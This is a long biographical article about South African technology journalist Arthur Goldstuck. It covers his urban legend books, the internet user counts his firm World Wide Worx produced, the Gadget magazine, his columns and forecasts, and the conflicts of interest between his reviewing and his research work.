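# Arthur Goldstuck: South African technology journalist and founder of World Wide Worx

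## Early newspaper journalism and the urban legend books

Arthur Goldstuck (born 1959) is a South African journalist, author and technology analyst. He heads World Wide Worx, a Johannesburg research firm best known for its figures on the country's internet use, and edits Gadget, an online magazine about consumer technology. South African broadcasters and newspapers regularly ask him to explain new technology, most recently generative AI (software that learns patterns from large amounts of data to produce text, images or other content). Many readers first saw his name on six paperbacks about urban legends that Penguin published between 1990 and 2010.

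Goldstuck grew up in Trompsburg, a small Free State town about an hour's drive south of Bloemfontein. He had read every book on the public library's science fiction shelf by the age of 12, according to Bizcommunity's *#BehindtheSelfie with... Arthur Goldstuck*. At the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, he was sports editor of the student newspaper and reviewed music. He finished his degree in about 1979 and stayed in the city, hoping to write about soccer and music for a living.

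### Newspapers and magazines

The fullest account of Goldstuck's early jobs is a 2009 interview with TechCentral, a South African technology news site, though it gives few dates. After some work for a community publication and various magazines, he spent four years as a sub-editor at the Sunday Times, where he checked and cut other people's copy and learnt the mechanics of the trade. He did the writing he cared about on the side, much of it for Frontline, a magazine run by Denis Beckett, whom he described as "an incredible mentor". A short biography on the website of iWeek, a South African internet industry conference, also lists The Friend, a Bloemfontein newspaper that has since closed, among the titles he wrote for, but gives no year.

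He also began writing features for the Weekly Mail (now the Mail & Guardian) on subcultures, technology and music. Anton Harber, Irwin Manoim and other journalists had founded the paper in 1985, after the liberal Rand Daily Mail closed. It reported on detentions and township resistance while emergency regulations restricted what newspapers could print, and the government shut it down for a month in 1988. Goldstuck told TechCentral that writing for the Weekly Mail and Frontline made him feel like a writer for the first time, though he still earned his living from sub-editing.

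He later joined the Weekly Mail's staff as news editor. An unsigned biography on the MyBroadband forum dates this to the early 1990s, and he had left the job by 1993, when the cover of his second legend book called him the former news editor. At some point he also helped to start PC Review, which ran in the paper. Goldstuck recalled in the SA Jewish Report's *New book helps us hitchhike the AI highway* (2023) that it was Manoim's idea to mark each article with one of three icons showing how much technical knowledge readers would need. The MyBroadband biography also says he was South African correspondent of Billboard, the American music trade magazine, throughout the 1990s. All of these details come from Goldstuck himself or from author biographies, which agree with one another but may well share a source.

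Alongside his journalism, Goldstuck published a few science fiction stories. "Streets on Fire", which he subtitled an urban fantasy, appeared in a 1985 anthology of South African science fiction. "The Fabulous Yesterdays", set in a future Johannesburg, ran in the fanzine Probe and in the South African edition of Playboy.

### A borrowed book and a man with a hook

An urban legend is a story with no traceable source that people pass on as true, usually as something that happened to a friend of a friend. Goldstuck had believed several of them before he knew the term. He heard one at boarding school in the Free State and retold it in *SA's urban myth storyteller strikes again* (De Waal, 2010). A couple in a parked car hear on the radio that a killer with a hook for a hand has escaped from an asylum. The girl insists on leaving, the boy drives off angrily, and when they reach her house they find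 the hook hanging from the door handle with a bloody stump attached. The version he knew was "very real, and very local". In his university residence he met students from other towns who placed the same event somewhere else. This made him suspicious, though he did not yet understand what kind of story it was.

Goldstuck found the explanation in *The Vanishing Hitchhiker*, a study by the American folklorist Jan Harold Brunvand that the writer Gus Silber lent him. He travelled to the United States to do his own research and wrote Brunvand a long letter. Brunvand replied that Goldstuck should write a book on South African legends. Goldstuck also traced the hook legend to what he took to be its ancestor, a tale about a highwayman with a hooked hand who grabs a traveller's saddlebags. The horse bolts, the leather holds and the highwayman's arm comes off. Goldstuck told De Waal that the older story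 was a warning to people who carried money through forests, and that the modern one is a warning to teenagers about lovers' lanes.

He gave TechCentral a different starting point, saying that writing about technology led directly to the first book because it had taught him to see patterns in trends. The two accounts are compatible, since a feature writer who follows fads will hear the same anecdote from several people who each vouch for it. Brunvand's book gave Goldstuck a name for what he was hearing.

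*The Rabbit in the Thorn Tree: Modern Myths & Urban Legends of South Africa* came out in 1990 and sold more than 10,000 copies, which counts as a bestseller in South Africa. Both it and its successor, *The Leopard in the Luggage: Urban Legends of Southern Africa* (1993), were general collections.

### The gardener who could strip a lawnmower

*Urban Legends of the 1995 World Cup* (Goldstuck, 2007) and the posts around it on his blog, Legends from a Small Country, reprint a story from the 1993 book that shows how he worked, along with other passages from the series.

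A woman in Johannesburg's northern suburbs hires a casual gardener, who offers to try to fix her broken lawnmower. Later she finds him cleaning and oiling its parts, which he has laid out in precise order on sheets of newspaper. The mower works again. She is impressed, then alarmed, because soldiers learn to lay out gun parts this way and she wonders how a migrant worker from Botswana would know that. She finds a small stash of weapons in his room and rushes to the police station. The story ends there, with no arrest and no word of what happened to the gardener.

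Goldstuck traced the legend to a column that Arnold Benjamin wrote in The Star, a Johannesburg daily, at the start of the 1980s. Benjamin assured him that it was then going round suburban book clubs, but this doesn't identify who first told it. Goldstuck read the legend as a product of years when whites saw every black person as a potential "terrorist". He also linked it to a more ordinary worry about burglaries and attacks in which householders suspected a recently hired gardener of being the inside man.

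The same chapter includes a similar story from the other side of the city. A former township activist told Goldstuck that in 1989 armed youths had surprised a police roadblock on the Soweto freeway and taken the officers' weapons, and that the police had hushed it up out of embarrassment. The man remembered sirens, house-to-house searches and the roadblock moving up the road a few days later, but he had not seen the raid and knew nobody who had taken part. Goldstuck compared this with a tale from his first book, in which township children in 1976 capture an armoured car by lobbing a potato, painted green to look like a grenade, through the turret. Both stories have foolish policemen, lost weapons and an official silence that would explain why no record exists. Goldstuck left open whether the roadblock raid had happened, which seems right, since the activist's details would fit either a real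 incident or an invented one.

### Ink in the Porridge

The third book, *Ink in the Porridge: Urban Legends of the South African Elections* (1994), covered only the country's first democratic election, held in April of that year. Goldstuck gathered much of the material online, which led a publisher to commission his 1995 internet handbook.

The title refers to a claim by Bantu Holomisa, the military ruler of the Transkei "homeland" and a candidate for the African National Congress (ANC). Officials planned to mark each voter's hand with ink to prevent double voting. Holomisa alleged that the governing National Party was putting invisible ink into porridge and feeding it to black people. Many of them ate porridge with their hands, so the ink would show up under the inspection lamps on election day and they would lose their vote. The Independent's *General has theory on cereal vote-killer* (1994),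 a Reuters report printed less than three weeks before the poll, describes him leading 4,000 supporters in East London in a chant of "Down with the porridge of the Boers". The ANC said it was baffled, and the National Party called the accusation absurd.

In *Myth and reality in the New South Africa*, Kaschula draws on Goldstuck's book and places the claim at two other Eastern Cape gatherings, in Port Elizabeth and Peddie, so Holomisa evidently repeated it. The lamps are infra-red in the Reuters report and ultraviolet in Kaschula's account. The National Party complained to the electoral authorities, who reprimanded Holomisa and left the ANC to pay the costs.

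The fear behind the story was older than the election. In 1946, Kaschula writes, a rumour spread in Bulawayo, in what is now Zimbabwe, that the colonial authorities had treated meat in government stores with a chemical to sterilise black men. Riots followed, and a few years later the same rumour set off more riots in Northern Rhodesia and Nyasaland. Kaschula, without crediting anyone else, interprets the rumours as sharing a theme. In each story, frightened whites used a food that stood for strength to make black people impotent, in 1994 by taking away their vote. Goldstuck's introduction to the book is less specific. He thought that election legends flourished where the daily struggle to get by met the "future shock" of politics, and that they had outgrown the urban legend's usual role as a cautionary tale.

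His tracing is easier to follow in the book's story about stolen cutlery. In June 1994 the magazine New African printed what it called a leak from the ANC. In the story, Nelson Mandela is at a banquet soon after his release from prison and jokes to the foreign minister, Pik Botha, that he would love to take home one of the gold knives and forks. Botha replies that he already has a set in his pocket. When Mandela is called on to speak, he offers to show the guests some magic. He says he will put a knife in his own pocket, say abracadabra, and make it turn up in Botha's.

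Goldstuck found almost the same text in an earlier gossip column in the Mail & Guardian, which presented it as a story told at the launch of the ANC's media centre. A joke had therefore become gossip and then news attributed to a source. He thought it came from a rugby legend, usually set on a Springbok tour of Britain in the 1960s, in which the players pocket the golden cutlery at a lord's castle and their manager asks to say grace. The manager prays in Afrikaans, which the host doesn't understand, and tells the players to put everything back before he finishes. Goldstuck also linked the legend to a story in which Paul Kruger, the Boer leader, drank from his finger bowl at Queen Victoria's table in 1877 and the queen tactfully did the same. This link is weak, because the Kruger story involves no theft and Goldstuck showed only that it shares a theme with the others. There is not much fear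 in these stories either. They interested him because legends collect around powerful people and historic events, and South Africa had plenty of both in 1994.

### Ghosts, hoaxes and half-belief

In *It's the age of half-belief*, an article for the Mail & Guardian, Goldstuck (1998) wrote that South Africans had stopped believing everything they heard and now believed half of it. With the 1994 election over, he moved on from the stories that had led people to stock up on candles and baked beans to stories about crime.

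*The Aardvark and the Caravan: South Africa's Greatest Urban Legends* followed in 1999, according to LitNet's *Arthur Goldstuck* (2006), though some lists give 1998.

*The Ghost That Closed Down the Town* (2006) followed after a gap of several years and applied the same treatment to ghost stories. Its title story concerns Amsterdam, a small town near the Swaziland border, where a wounded Boer horseman is supposed to ride the streets on Saturday nights while the residents stay indoors. Goldstuck found that nobody in Amsterdam believed the story and many had never heard it, but visitors told it after they had left. The book also covers the Uniondale hitchhiker, a ghostly young woman who accepts lifts and disappears on the way. Her story is a version of the one that gave Brunvand's book its title. In a talk that Lionel Slier reported, Goldstuck described a motorcyclist who reached Willowmore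 and found his passenger gone, and pointed out that Americans tell the same story.

The last of the six, *The Burglar in the Bin Bag: Urban Legends, Hoaxes and Mass Hysteria* (2010), dealt largely with scares that spread by e-mail. The title comes from a warning that burglars were hiding behind the rubbish bags at the end of people's driveways. The publisher's page for the e-book, Penguin Random House South Africa's *Burglar in the Bin Bag* (2012), also lists the infected needles supposedly left on Cape Town cinema seats in 1999 and a tornado predicted to strike Johannesburg and Pretoria on 8 October 2007. Goldstuck had written about the tornado on his blog that day. The weather service had forecast severe thunderstorms with damaging winds. By the time the warning had passed through a hospital group's staff briefing and a chain of e-mails and faxes, it included a tornado due at five o'clock.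 The forecasters denied it, but callers spent the afternoon disputing the denial on the radio.

The book also covers the rumour that the government meant to abolish Christmas. In *Christmas not cancelled shock!*, Goldstuck (2008) traced it to an August 2004 report in the Sunday Times. The paper quoted Rufus Malatjie, the official in charge of a review of public holidays, as saying that he could not guarantee Christmas Day would survive. The ANC and the responsible minister denied any such plan within a day. The story spread worldwide anyway, and in December 2007 Goldstuck still heard it from conservative white South Africans as evidence that the ANC wanted to take their Christmas away. He told De Waal that legends "tend to reflect fears rather than hopes".

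### Reception

The press mostly treated the books as entertainment with some scepticism mixed in. The Mail & Guardian's *And now for something out of this world* (2006) said the ghost book brought out the country's history and personalities, but warned readers hoping for an eerie mood that Goldstuck "spoils the fun" by explaining how each legend probably started. It recommended a rival collection by Pat Hopkins to them instead. A reader's note on the website Fourmilab (2003) called *The Aardvark and the Caravan* "amusing but rather lightweight".

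People who study legends have made more use of his work. By Goldstuck's account, Brunvand kept up a correspondence with him, and Kaschula, a scholar of African languages, treated *Ink in the Porridge* as a record of what people were saying in 1994. *Floor Polisher Hospital Deaths* (2001), an entry on the American fact-checking site Snopes, calls him a folklorist and praises the detail of his online file on a famous 1996 hoax, in which a cleaner at a Bloemfontein hospital kills a patient every Friday by unplugging the life-support machine to run her floor polisher.

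This method, though, limits the books' value as evidence. Folklorists try to record who told a story, to whom and on what occasion, because the same tale can be a joke in one setting and a warning in another. Goldstuck retold nearly everything in his own brisk voice. *The Rabbit in the Thorn Tree* thanks its tellers in a list without matching them to their stories, on the grounds that many tales reached him from several people in identical form, and the bibliographies do not show the source of each text. It can be hard to tell whether a familiar foreign legend was already circulating in South Africa or whether he was introducing it to South African readers. *The Leopard in the Luggage* opens with a statement that it is not an academic analysis and that its main purpose is to entertain. The passages that cite a named columnist or a dated clipping, like those on the gardener and the cutlery,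 are much stronger evidence than the rest.

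## The 1995 internet handbook and the founding of World Wide Worx

Goldstuck had used online bulletin boards, newsgroups (public discussion forums) and e-mail for *Ink in the Porridge* when few South Africans used them, and he described this in the book's introduction. Sunday Times journalist Greg Gordon then wrote an article about Goldstuck's methods, which led the publisher Struik to ask Goldstuck for a guide to the internet in South Africa. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Internet* came out in September 1995. Goldstuck told TechCentral that the country had fewer than 100,000 internet users that month, and called his timing "phenomenally lucky".

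With so few people online, most of the book's readers must have been newcomers. The second edition, from 1996, has 249 pages. The third, from 1998, has 336 and is presented as an African handbook instead of a South African one. Goldstuck followed the handbook with *The Art of Business on the Internet* (1996), *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Going Wireless* (2005), *How to Buy a Cellphone in South Africa* (2006, with Steven Ambrose), *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Going Mobile* (2007) and *The Mobile Office* (2008).

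In *WEB FEET*, a newspaper column from the same period, Goldstuck (1996) addressed advertisers' recurring question of how many people were really on the internet. He compared American surveys with estimates ranging from 10 million to 37 million, and showed that much of the gap came from differences in what they counted. One survey left out subscribers to services like America Online. Another found 37 million people with access, of whom 24 million had used it in the past three months and 18 million had used the web. South Africa had no survey, he wrote, because its internet service providers (ISPs) squabbled over the questions and what counted as access. The accepted guess was up to 250,000 people.

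### Media Africa and Acuity

After the handbook appeared, people began asking Goldstuck for advice. He told TechCentral that he had no idea what to charge and that he soon learnt he "couldn't consult without first doing research". He formed a company, Media Africa, with his media colleague Cathy Stadler and a young online publisher, Herman Manson. Its first project, in 1997, was to count South Africa's internet users.

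Sources disagree about when Media Africa's internet research began. The biography on MyBroadband dates the research to 1996–2000, while ITWeb's *Internet access in SA* (2002) dates it to 1997–2000 and says that Goldstuck had published his own estimates from 1995. The 1997 start fits better with his April 1996 column, in which he said he knew of no South African survey.

Media Africa also published books and launched the online magazine Gadget before it joined the Acuity Group, a company listed on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, during the dot-com boom. MyBroadband dates the sale to 1999, which is plausible because press reports describe Goldstuck as managing director of Media Africa in June 1999 and of Acuity Internet in May 2000. He told TechCentral that the relationship had plainly failed within six months, and that Acuity's chief executive had told him "this Internet stuff was passé".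 If the sale was in 1999, he stayed for roughly another half-year or more after reaching that conclusion. He founded World Wide Worx at the start of 2001 and took the annual internet count with him. Espi'al Consulting also left the group, buying itself out, ITWeb reported.

### Counting internet users

For the 1997 survey, Goldstuck and Stadler questioned more than 80 ISPs. The Mail & Guardian's *SA Internet market 50% larger* (1997) reported 154,276 dial-up users, 50% more than earlier estimates, and about 600,000 users in total.

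ITWeb's *Survey finds Internet in SA growing by 10% a month* (1998) gives the arithmetic behind the larger number. Companies mostly went online through leased lines, permanent connections shared by a whole office. The ISPs reported more than 2,000 of these, and the researchers assumed 100 users on each, or 200,000 in all. They added 100,000 students, the accepted minimum out of more than 500,000 who could have gone online through the universities' network. With the dial-up customers whom the ISPs had counted, the total came to about 450,000. This left out the leased lines of Telkom (the national phone company) and another large ISP, so Goldstuck and Stadler judged that the true total was probably above 600,000. The dial-up customers made up only about a quarter of that number.

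Six months later, at the end of March 1998, South Africa had 1.04 million internet users, according to ITWeb's *Media Africa reports massive growth in SA Internet market* (1998). Goldstuck called this level critical mass. Dial-up customers had risen by about 86,000, so roughly four-fifths of the increase came from corporate and academic users, whom the researchers relied on assumptions to count. The Internet Service Providers' Association endorsed the survey.

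An ITWeb columnist had already objected in *The numbers game* (1998) that the usual totals counted people twice if they had access both at home and at work. In *Yet more number games* (1998), the same columnist was kinder to the second survey, accepting it as an accurate picture of the providers in March but questioning who had decided that a million users made a critical mass. The columnist's own guesses were not much firmer, since in July the columnist thought the market would probably level off at about 1.5 million users, but by November claimed it had more than that on dial-up alone.

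The clearest exchange about method came in May 2000, when Media Africa estimated that there were 1.82 million internet users at the end of 1999. De Wet (2000) noted in *Local survey shows slower Internet growth* that the survey assumed one user for each of 560,000 dial-up accounts, although other studies had found two or three active users on the average home account. Goldstuck replied that many of these people also had access at work, so the overlap between home and work users offset the undercount.

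This answer is only partly convincing. With two users per account, the errors would cancel only if 560,000 of the survey's 980,000 corporate users were also home users. With three users per account, the overlap would have to be larger than the corporate total. The 980,000 was an estimate that assumed 200 users on each of 4,900 leased lines. Media Africa had assumed 100 per line in 1997, which would have given 490,000. Offices were connecting more of their staff by the time of the later survey, and the earlier rate was meant to be conservative, but de Wet's report gives no measurement to justify doubling it.

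World Wide Worx later distinguished more clearly between accounts and people. In *SA internet access grows* (2007), Goldstuck expected more than 800,000 broadband accounts by the end of the year but only 650,000 separate users, a third of whom also had another kind of connection. He put the total number of internet users at 3.85 million, or one South African in 12. In 2002, when the figure was 2.89 million, he had warned that at current growth rates only one in ten would be online by 2006. Growth was even slower than that. The country passed 10% only with the 2010 study, which put users at 5.3 million, up from 4.6 million a year earlier, according to *SA internet users pass five million* (2010).

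World Wide Worx then changed how it counted users again because of internet use on cellphones. For the 2012 study, it combined its own surveys with provider interviews and other market intelligence. The Media Online's *Internet has awoken in South Africa* (2012) reported 8.5 million users at the end of 2011, up from 6.8 million in 2010. Of these, 6.02 million used computers or tablets and 2.48 million went online only by phone. By 2016, the total was 21 million, according to World Wide Worx's *SA Internet penetration to reach 40% in 2017* (2017). That report also used the Target Group Index, a consumer survey of 15,000 interviews by the research company Ask Afrika.

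### Rival totals

Other researchers were finding many more users by then. In *The New Wave*, a survey report from the University of the Witwatersrand, de Lanerolle (2012) estimated that 12.3 million people aged 15 or older were online. World Wide Worx expected its own count to pass 10 million by the end of that year. Part of the difference may come from how people understood the question. About 10% of the users in de Lanerolle's survey did not know they were using the internet, so a survey that only asked people whether they were online would miss them. That is only about 1.2 million people, though, which leaves some of the gap unexplained. In July 2013, an industry body for online publishers announced a figure of 14 million, which it said was higher than earlier reports had suggested. TechCentral quoted a consultant who also blamed confusion among survey respondents.

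Goldstuck's total soon came close to that number. When the American investment firm Kleiner Perkins Caufield & Byers claimed 20 million South African users for 2013, HumanIPO's *KPCB internet data on SA questionable* gave his own figure as 13.8 million. He praised the firm's global work but said that poor definitions had led to bad local data, and that it overstated the total "by at least 50 per cent", though the difference is about 45%. He also counted 16.3 million smartphones in the country, 2.5 million more than his number of internet users. Either some people owned more than one smartphone or many owners never went online. If many never went online, the definition of a user matters a good deal.

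### Small businesses and large brands

World Wide Worx also runs regular studies of mobile phone use, small businesses, social media and, more recently, AI in companies. For its 2012 survey of small and medium enterprises, it interviewed 2,000 decision-makers chosen at random from databases of more than 70,000 companies. In Goldstuck's *Internet Matters*, which condenses a longer report, 79% of businesses with a website said they were profitable, compared with 59% of those without one.

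Goldstuck concluded that small businesses should make a web presence a priority. But the survey can't show that websites caused the difference, since a profitable business can more easily afford one. In the same survey, only 41% of auditors, accountants and insurance brokers had websites, yet 78% of businesses in financial services were doing well and saw little need to modernise.

Thirty per cent of small businesses with a website said they could not have existed without it. Since 63% of all active small businesses had a website, this was about a fifth of the sector. Goldstuck applied that share to the sector's 7.8 million jobs and wrote that as many as 1.56 million would have been in jeopardy without the internet. The calculation assumes that these businesses employed as many people on average as the others, and that their owners were right that they could not have existed without a website.

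The social media study, *South African Social Media Landscape 2012* (2012), used a different kind of data. World Wide Worx worked with Fuseware, an information analysis company that collected figures directly from Twitter. From its own research, World Wide Worx had estimated that Twitter had 2.2 million South African users at the end of June and was gaining 100,000 a month. Fuseware counted 2.4 million at the end of August, which matched that estimate. This is a better check than most of the firm's estimates have had.

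The two companies also interviewed representatives of 61 major brands. Of these, 95% had some kind of social media strategy for consumers, but only 51% thought their Facebook efforts were effective, and 33% thought their Twitter efforts were. Nine in ten used Facebook. Only one in five used Mxit, a local messaging service that was the country's most popular platform, with 9.35 million users. The sample was small, so each brand accounts for more than one and a half percentage points. The 2020 edition of World Wide Worx's *SA Social Media Landscape* surveyed more than 100 large brands and again found about nine in ten on Facebook, with 77% on Twitter. Goldstuck presented a new edition with the research company Ornico in June 2025, according to Bizcommunity's *SA Social Media Landscape Report 2025* (2025).

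### Who pays

World Wide Worx earns money from sponsorship, research for corporate clients and report sales. The full 2012 social media study cost R13,000 for single-site use. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, sponsored the 2010 internet count. The web portal howzit MSN sponsored the 2012 edition, and Dark Fibre Africa, a wholesale fibre company, sponsored the 2017 edition. Sponsors' executives often appear beside Goldstuck in the announcements. In the 2017 announcement, a Dark Fibre Africa executive called for a national fibre internet backbone.

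Goldstuck told TechCentral in 2009 that the firm produced ten independent reports a year besides its client work and was willing to say things that might upset paying clients. TechCentral gives the example of his criticism of mobile interconnection fees, which one network charges another for delivering a call to its customer. These fees made calls between networks expensive. In World Wide Worx's *Interconnect cut ‘a small victory’* (2009), the firm says it started the campaign against the fees in 2005. Goldstuck and Ambrose printed a petition in their cellphone book the next year and invited readers to send objections to the minister and the regulator.

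The government stepped in only in 2009, after the opposition politician Patricia de Lille raised the matter in Parliament. The networks agreed to cut the peak fee from R1.25 to 89c, and Goldstuck said it could fall as low as 30c. The claim that the firm was first comes from the firm itself, and TechCentral doesn't say whether any of the networks was a client. Still, the campaign put Goldstuck in open conflict with some of the largest companies in the market he studied.

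In 2012 Google South Africa commissioned Goldstuck's firm, World Wide Worx, to measure the country's internet economy. The firm's *Internet 2% of SA economy* (2012) put it at R59 billion for 2011, or 2% of GDP. The Mail & Guardian's *Growth spurt for online economy* (2012) described the firm as independent and named Google as the client in the same sentence.

There were no official figures, so the firm built up the total from company revenues, user numbers and average costs. The largest part, R29.2 billion for internet access and presence, matches the sum of the telecoms operators' data revenue and the ISPs' revenue in *Internet Matters*. But ISPs paid Telkom to carry their customers' data, so some money may be counted twice. Google, the sponsor, did not provide a South African breakdown of its revenue, so the firm estimated Google's advertising business at R1.52 billion, exactly twice its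 forecast for conventional online media sites. The Boston Consulting Group also estimated the whole internet economy at 2% of GDP, which is some reassurance, although World Wide Worx had borrowed that company's definition.

Goldstuck forecast a rise to 2.5% by 2016, using a model he called the Digital Participation Curve, in which people need about five years online before they shop or do other business there with confidence. He had noticed that only 370,000 of the 2.8 million South Africans online in 2001 had registered with internet shops, close to the 354,000 who had been online in 1996. He inferred that these were largely the same people, and that the rest would be ready to shop online by 2006. Online retail did grow by 30% that year, compared with the 15% expected from ordinary trend lines. The forecast did well, but the similar totals don't establish that the people shopping online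 in 2001 were the same ones who had been online in 1996.

The study ended with advice to the government to release unused radio spectrum, license faster networks quickly and help lower the cost of access. Google, the study's sponsor, stood to gain from all of this, but Goldstuck had been making much the same case for years. He told de Wet in 2000 that competition for Telkom would lower prices, and in 2002 he blamed Telkom and the regulators for the slow growth in internet use. Because he already held similar views, the recommendations are weak evidence that Google influenced him.

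### Users of the figures and the broadband council

Consultants and academics have relied on the firm's numbers, and according to biographical notes on Goldstuck, the International Telecommunication Union has used them too. He had adopted the Boston Consulting Group's definition for the Google study, and the group's *Whither the Internet in Africa?* cited his survey of small businesses as evidence that those with websites were more often profitable.

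TechCentral's *Sibisi, Gillwald named to broadband council* (2014) lists Goldstuck among the members of the National Broadband Advisory Council. The communications minister, Yunus Carrim, launched the council in March 2014 to advise him on carrying out South Africa Connect, the new national broadband policy. The council's deputy chair was Alison Gillwald, whose organisation, Research ICT Africa, had collaborated on the university survey with the much higher user count.

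President Jacob Zuma split the communications department in two that May. The council then answered to a different minister, Siyabonga Cwele, who attended none of its meetings. It did not meet at all in 2015. Gillwald and the chair, Sibusiso Sibisi, resigned that December, and by mid-January 2016 Goldstuck had confirmed that he had also quit. He told TechCentral that without a way to reach the minister, the council existed "on paper but not in practice", and that he had already been thinking of leaving.

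## Gadget, newspaper columns and broadcasting, 1998 to 2022

Goldstuck kept writing for the press while he built the research business. Much of this work appeared in Gadget, which Media Africa launched in 1998 after setting up a publishing arm, TechCentral reported. World Wide Worx later took over as publisher, and Goldstuck is still editor-in-chief.

### Gadget

The company's accounts of the magazine's history differ slightly. World Wide Worx's *Publishing*, an undated page on the firm's website, puts the launch in February 1998 and calls Gadget the country's first web-only technology magazine. In 2019, Gadget's *About Us* page gave the month as March. World Wide Worx's *SA gets first car tech magazine* (2022) calls it "South Africa's longest-running technology magazine", without limiting the claim to the web. Bizcommunity's *New editor for Gadget* had earlier said, more cautiously, that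 Gadget was "reputed to be" the longest-running online one. ITWeb was also covering technology online in 1998, so the claims depend partly on treating ITWeb as a news service rather than a magazine.

Gadget reviews products for ordinary buyers, and its subjects have ranged from smart pens and cars to wind-up radios and high-tech launderettes. Reviewers assess whether a product is ready to use, easy to use, working as advertised, innovative and good value. They sometimes add a red light to warn readers not to buy, an orange one to advise them to check the small print, or a green one to show that it is safe to go ahead. The format suits Goldstuck's taste, since he told Bizcommunity in 2018 that complexity in technology is "a design flaw".

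Gadget is a small operation. Sean Bacher, who had edited the trade title Computing SA, became its editor shortly before its 12th anniversary in 2010. In 2019 the magazine listed only Goldstuck, Bacher and one other writer, and its e-mail digest had about 6,500 subscribers. The Mail & Guardian has republished some of its articles, and according to World Wide Worx's *About Us*, Gadget also supplied the technology pages of Microsoft's MSN portal in South Africa.

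In February 2022 the firm added a sister title, GadgetWheels, about cars and their technology. Goldstuck said electric vehicle launches had reached "near-gridlock" that year. Gadget also opened a news channel that month on Ayoba, a chat app with more than 12 million users across Africa. The announcement gives the channel's following after three weeks as "20,0000", which could mean 20,000 or 200,000.

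### The columns and the blog

Goldstuck wrote two weekly newspaper columns. One covered gadgets, and his HuffPost biography describes it as the most widely syndicated technology column in South Africa, a claim that presumably comes from him. The other covered technology trends for Business Times, the business section of the Sunday Times, where he had once been a sub-editor. He was still covering both subjects in early 2026, when he wrote for Business Day about smart glasses and robots at CES, the annual electronics show in Las Vegas.

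Goldstuck was more playful on Thought Leader, the Mail & Guardian's blogging site. In September 2007 he followed the growth of Facebook's national networks as if they were teams in a league. South Africa's network grew from 250,000 members on 8 September to 300,000 on 25 September, or by his figure nearly 3,000 a day. He headed a post "Calamity!" when Sweden pushed South Africa from sixth place to seventh.

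A few weeks later he looked at which politicians' names came up most on blogs and Facebook, and published the result as "Web 2.0 has voted: Zuma for president". He wrote that the contest to succeed Thabo Mbeki was between Jacob Zuma and "not Jacob Zuma", with Cyril Ramaphosa and Tokyo Sexwale hardly mentioned. The ANC elected Zuma as its leader that December, and he became president of South Africa in 2009. The post identified the front-runner, but counting mentions was a doubtful way to do it. People also write about politicians they dislike, and the party delegates who chose Zuma were not the "chattering elite" whose posts Goldstuck had analysed.

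### How his forecasts turned out

Goldstuck's forecasts were usually about products he had already seen at a trade show or launch. *The gadgets that will connect 2015 to your past and future*, which he wrote for the Mail & Guardian after CES 2015, sorts the coming year's technology by price. He told readers to expect a reversible USB plug, which is now the standard connector on phones and laptops. He also expected cheap fitness bands to start measuring heart rate, replacing "those hideous chest bands". Fitbit and Apple released wrist devices with heart-rate sensors that year.

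He was cautious about cars, and wrote that self-driving was "next decade's model". The timing was good, since Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, although he had been writing about cars that people buy. Other predictions in the column are too vague to check. For example, he wrote that smart homes would become more mainstream "once" companies like Samsung and Apple released better controls, but gave no date.

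Another 2015 column, listed in the Mail & Guardian's index of his work (titled *Arthur Goldstruck*, a misspelling), described a "quiet rebirth" of QR codes, the square barcodes that many people had dismissed. South Africans were starting to pay for coffee with them, and during the Covid-19 pandemic restaurants in many countries used them instead of printed menus.

He judged BlackBerry less well. In 2012 he told ITWeb that talk in South Africa of the company's coming demise had more to do with media perception than with the market. This was fair at the time, since BlackBerry phones were still very popular there, but it was a poor guide to the company's future. A year later BlackBerry agreed to a takeover by a consortium led by Fairfax Financial, one of its shareholders. Wilson (2013), in *BlackBerry's future in the balance*, quoted Goldstuck's view that going private was probably the company's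 best course, but the takeover fell through within weeks.

By 2015 Goldstuck was calling BlackBerry "yesterday's smartphone" in his column, but after attending the company's security summit in New York, he thought it looked like the future leader in mobile security. As this suggested, BlackBerry stopped making its own phones in 2016 and turned to software, but it never came to dominate security. In 2025 it sold its main cybersecurity business for a fraction of what it had paid for it. The first of Goldstuck's two optimistic judgements about BlackBerry appeared in an article that also quoted a confident company executive, and the second followed the company's own event.

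### Broadcasting and honours

Radio and television stations use Goldstuck as a commentator on technology news. A biography on the Famous Faces website lists CNN, CNBC Africa, SABC TV, Newzroom Afrika and eNCA among them, but gives no programmes or dates. eNCA interviewed him about his book on AI around the start of 2024.

His main honours are awards in three categories of the Telkom ICT Journalist of the Year competition between 2002 and 2004, and the 2013 Distinguished Service in ICT Award from the Institute of IT Professionals South Africa. In 2022 Esomar, an international association for market researchers, put him on its Insights 250 list.

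### Reviewer and researcher

Goldstuck reviews technology companies' products and attends their events, and his firm sells research to some of the same companies. Gadget and World Wide Worx share an owner, a website and some staff. Goldstuck posts announcements for both on the World Wide Worx site, where news of GadgetWheels appears on the same page as the 2012 study for Google. Steven Ambrose, Gadget's senior reviewer and from 2010 its associate editor, was also managing director of WWW Strategy.

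Goldstuck's journalism also publicised his firm's research. In 2008 he reported on Thought Leader that South African businesses were finally taking to internet phone calls, citing a study that World Wide Worx released that day. His biography on the blog identified him as the head of the firm, and the note at the end of his 2015 forecasts column gave both his jobs, but neither named the companies that were paying the firm.

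This matters when he praises companies by name. In the 2018 Bizcommunity interview, he listed businesses that were "getting it right", including Cisco and Dark Fibre Africa. The interview doesn't mention that both had sponsored his annual internet count. But he named 28 companies, so the two former sponsors could easily have been there on merit. When asked what the industry should improve, he called the telecoms operators and banks "the worst offenders" at becoming properly digital, although financial services companies were among his firm's clients.

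Goldstuck told TechCentral that the firm would risk upsetting paying clients, and the Publishing page says that Gadget and its sister publications welcome advertisers but "do not depend on advertising for their survival". A magazine with other income can risk annoying an advertiser. But if that income comes from research, and a research client makes the phone under review, the magazine faces commercial pressure from the client instead. Neither statement explains what Gadget does in that case.

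The research can also serve as publicity for the companies involved. According to the Famous Faces biography, the firm's "Cloud in Africa" project won the business-to-business marketing category at the 2019 Sabre Awards Africa, which are public relations awards. None of this shows that a client ever bought a good review. Some of the record suggests otherwise, since Goldstuck was blaming Telkom for slow internet growth in the same period that Telkom's competition honoured him. His reviews would still be easier to trust if each one disclosed any business his firm had done with the manufacturer.

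### Artificial intelligence before ChatGPT

By late 2017, Goldstuck regularly wrote about AI in his columns. In *Dr Goodnight wants us to sleep easy about AI* (Goldstuck, 2017), published that October, he was sceptical of the industry's newcomers, many of whom hoped to make their fortunes from the "mystique" around the subject. The title presumably refers to Jim Goodnight, co-founder of the analytics company SAS, who had been in the business for decades.

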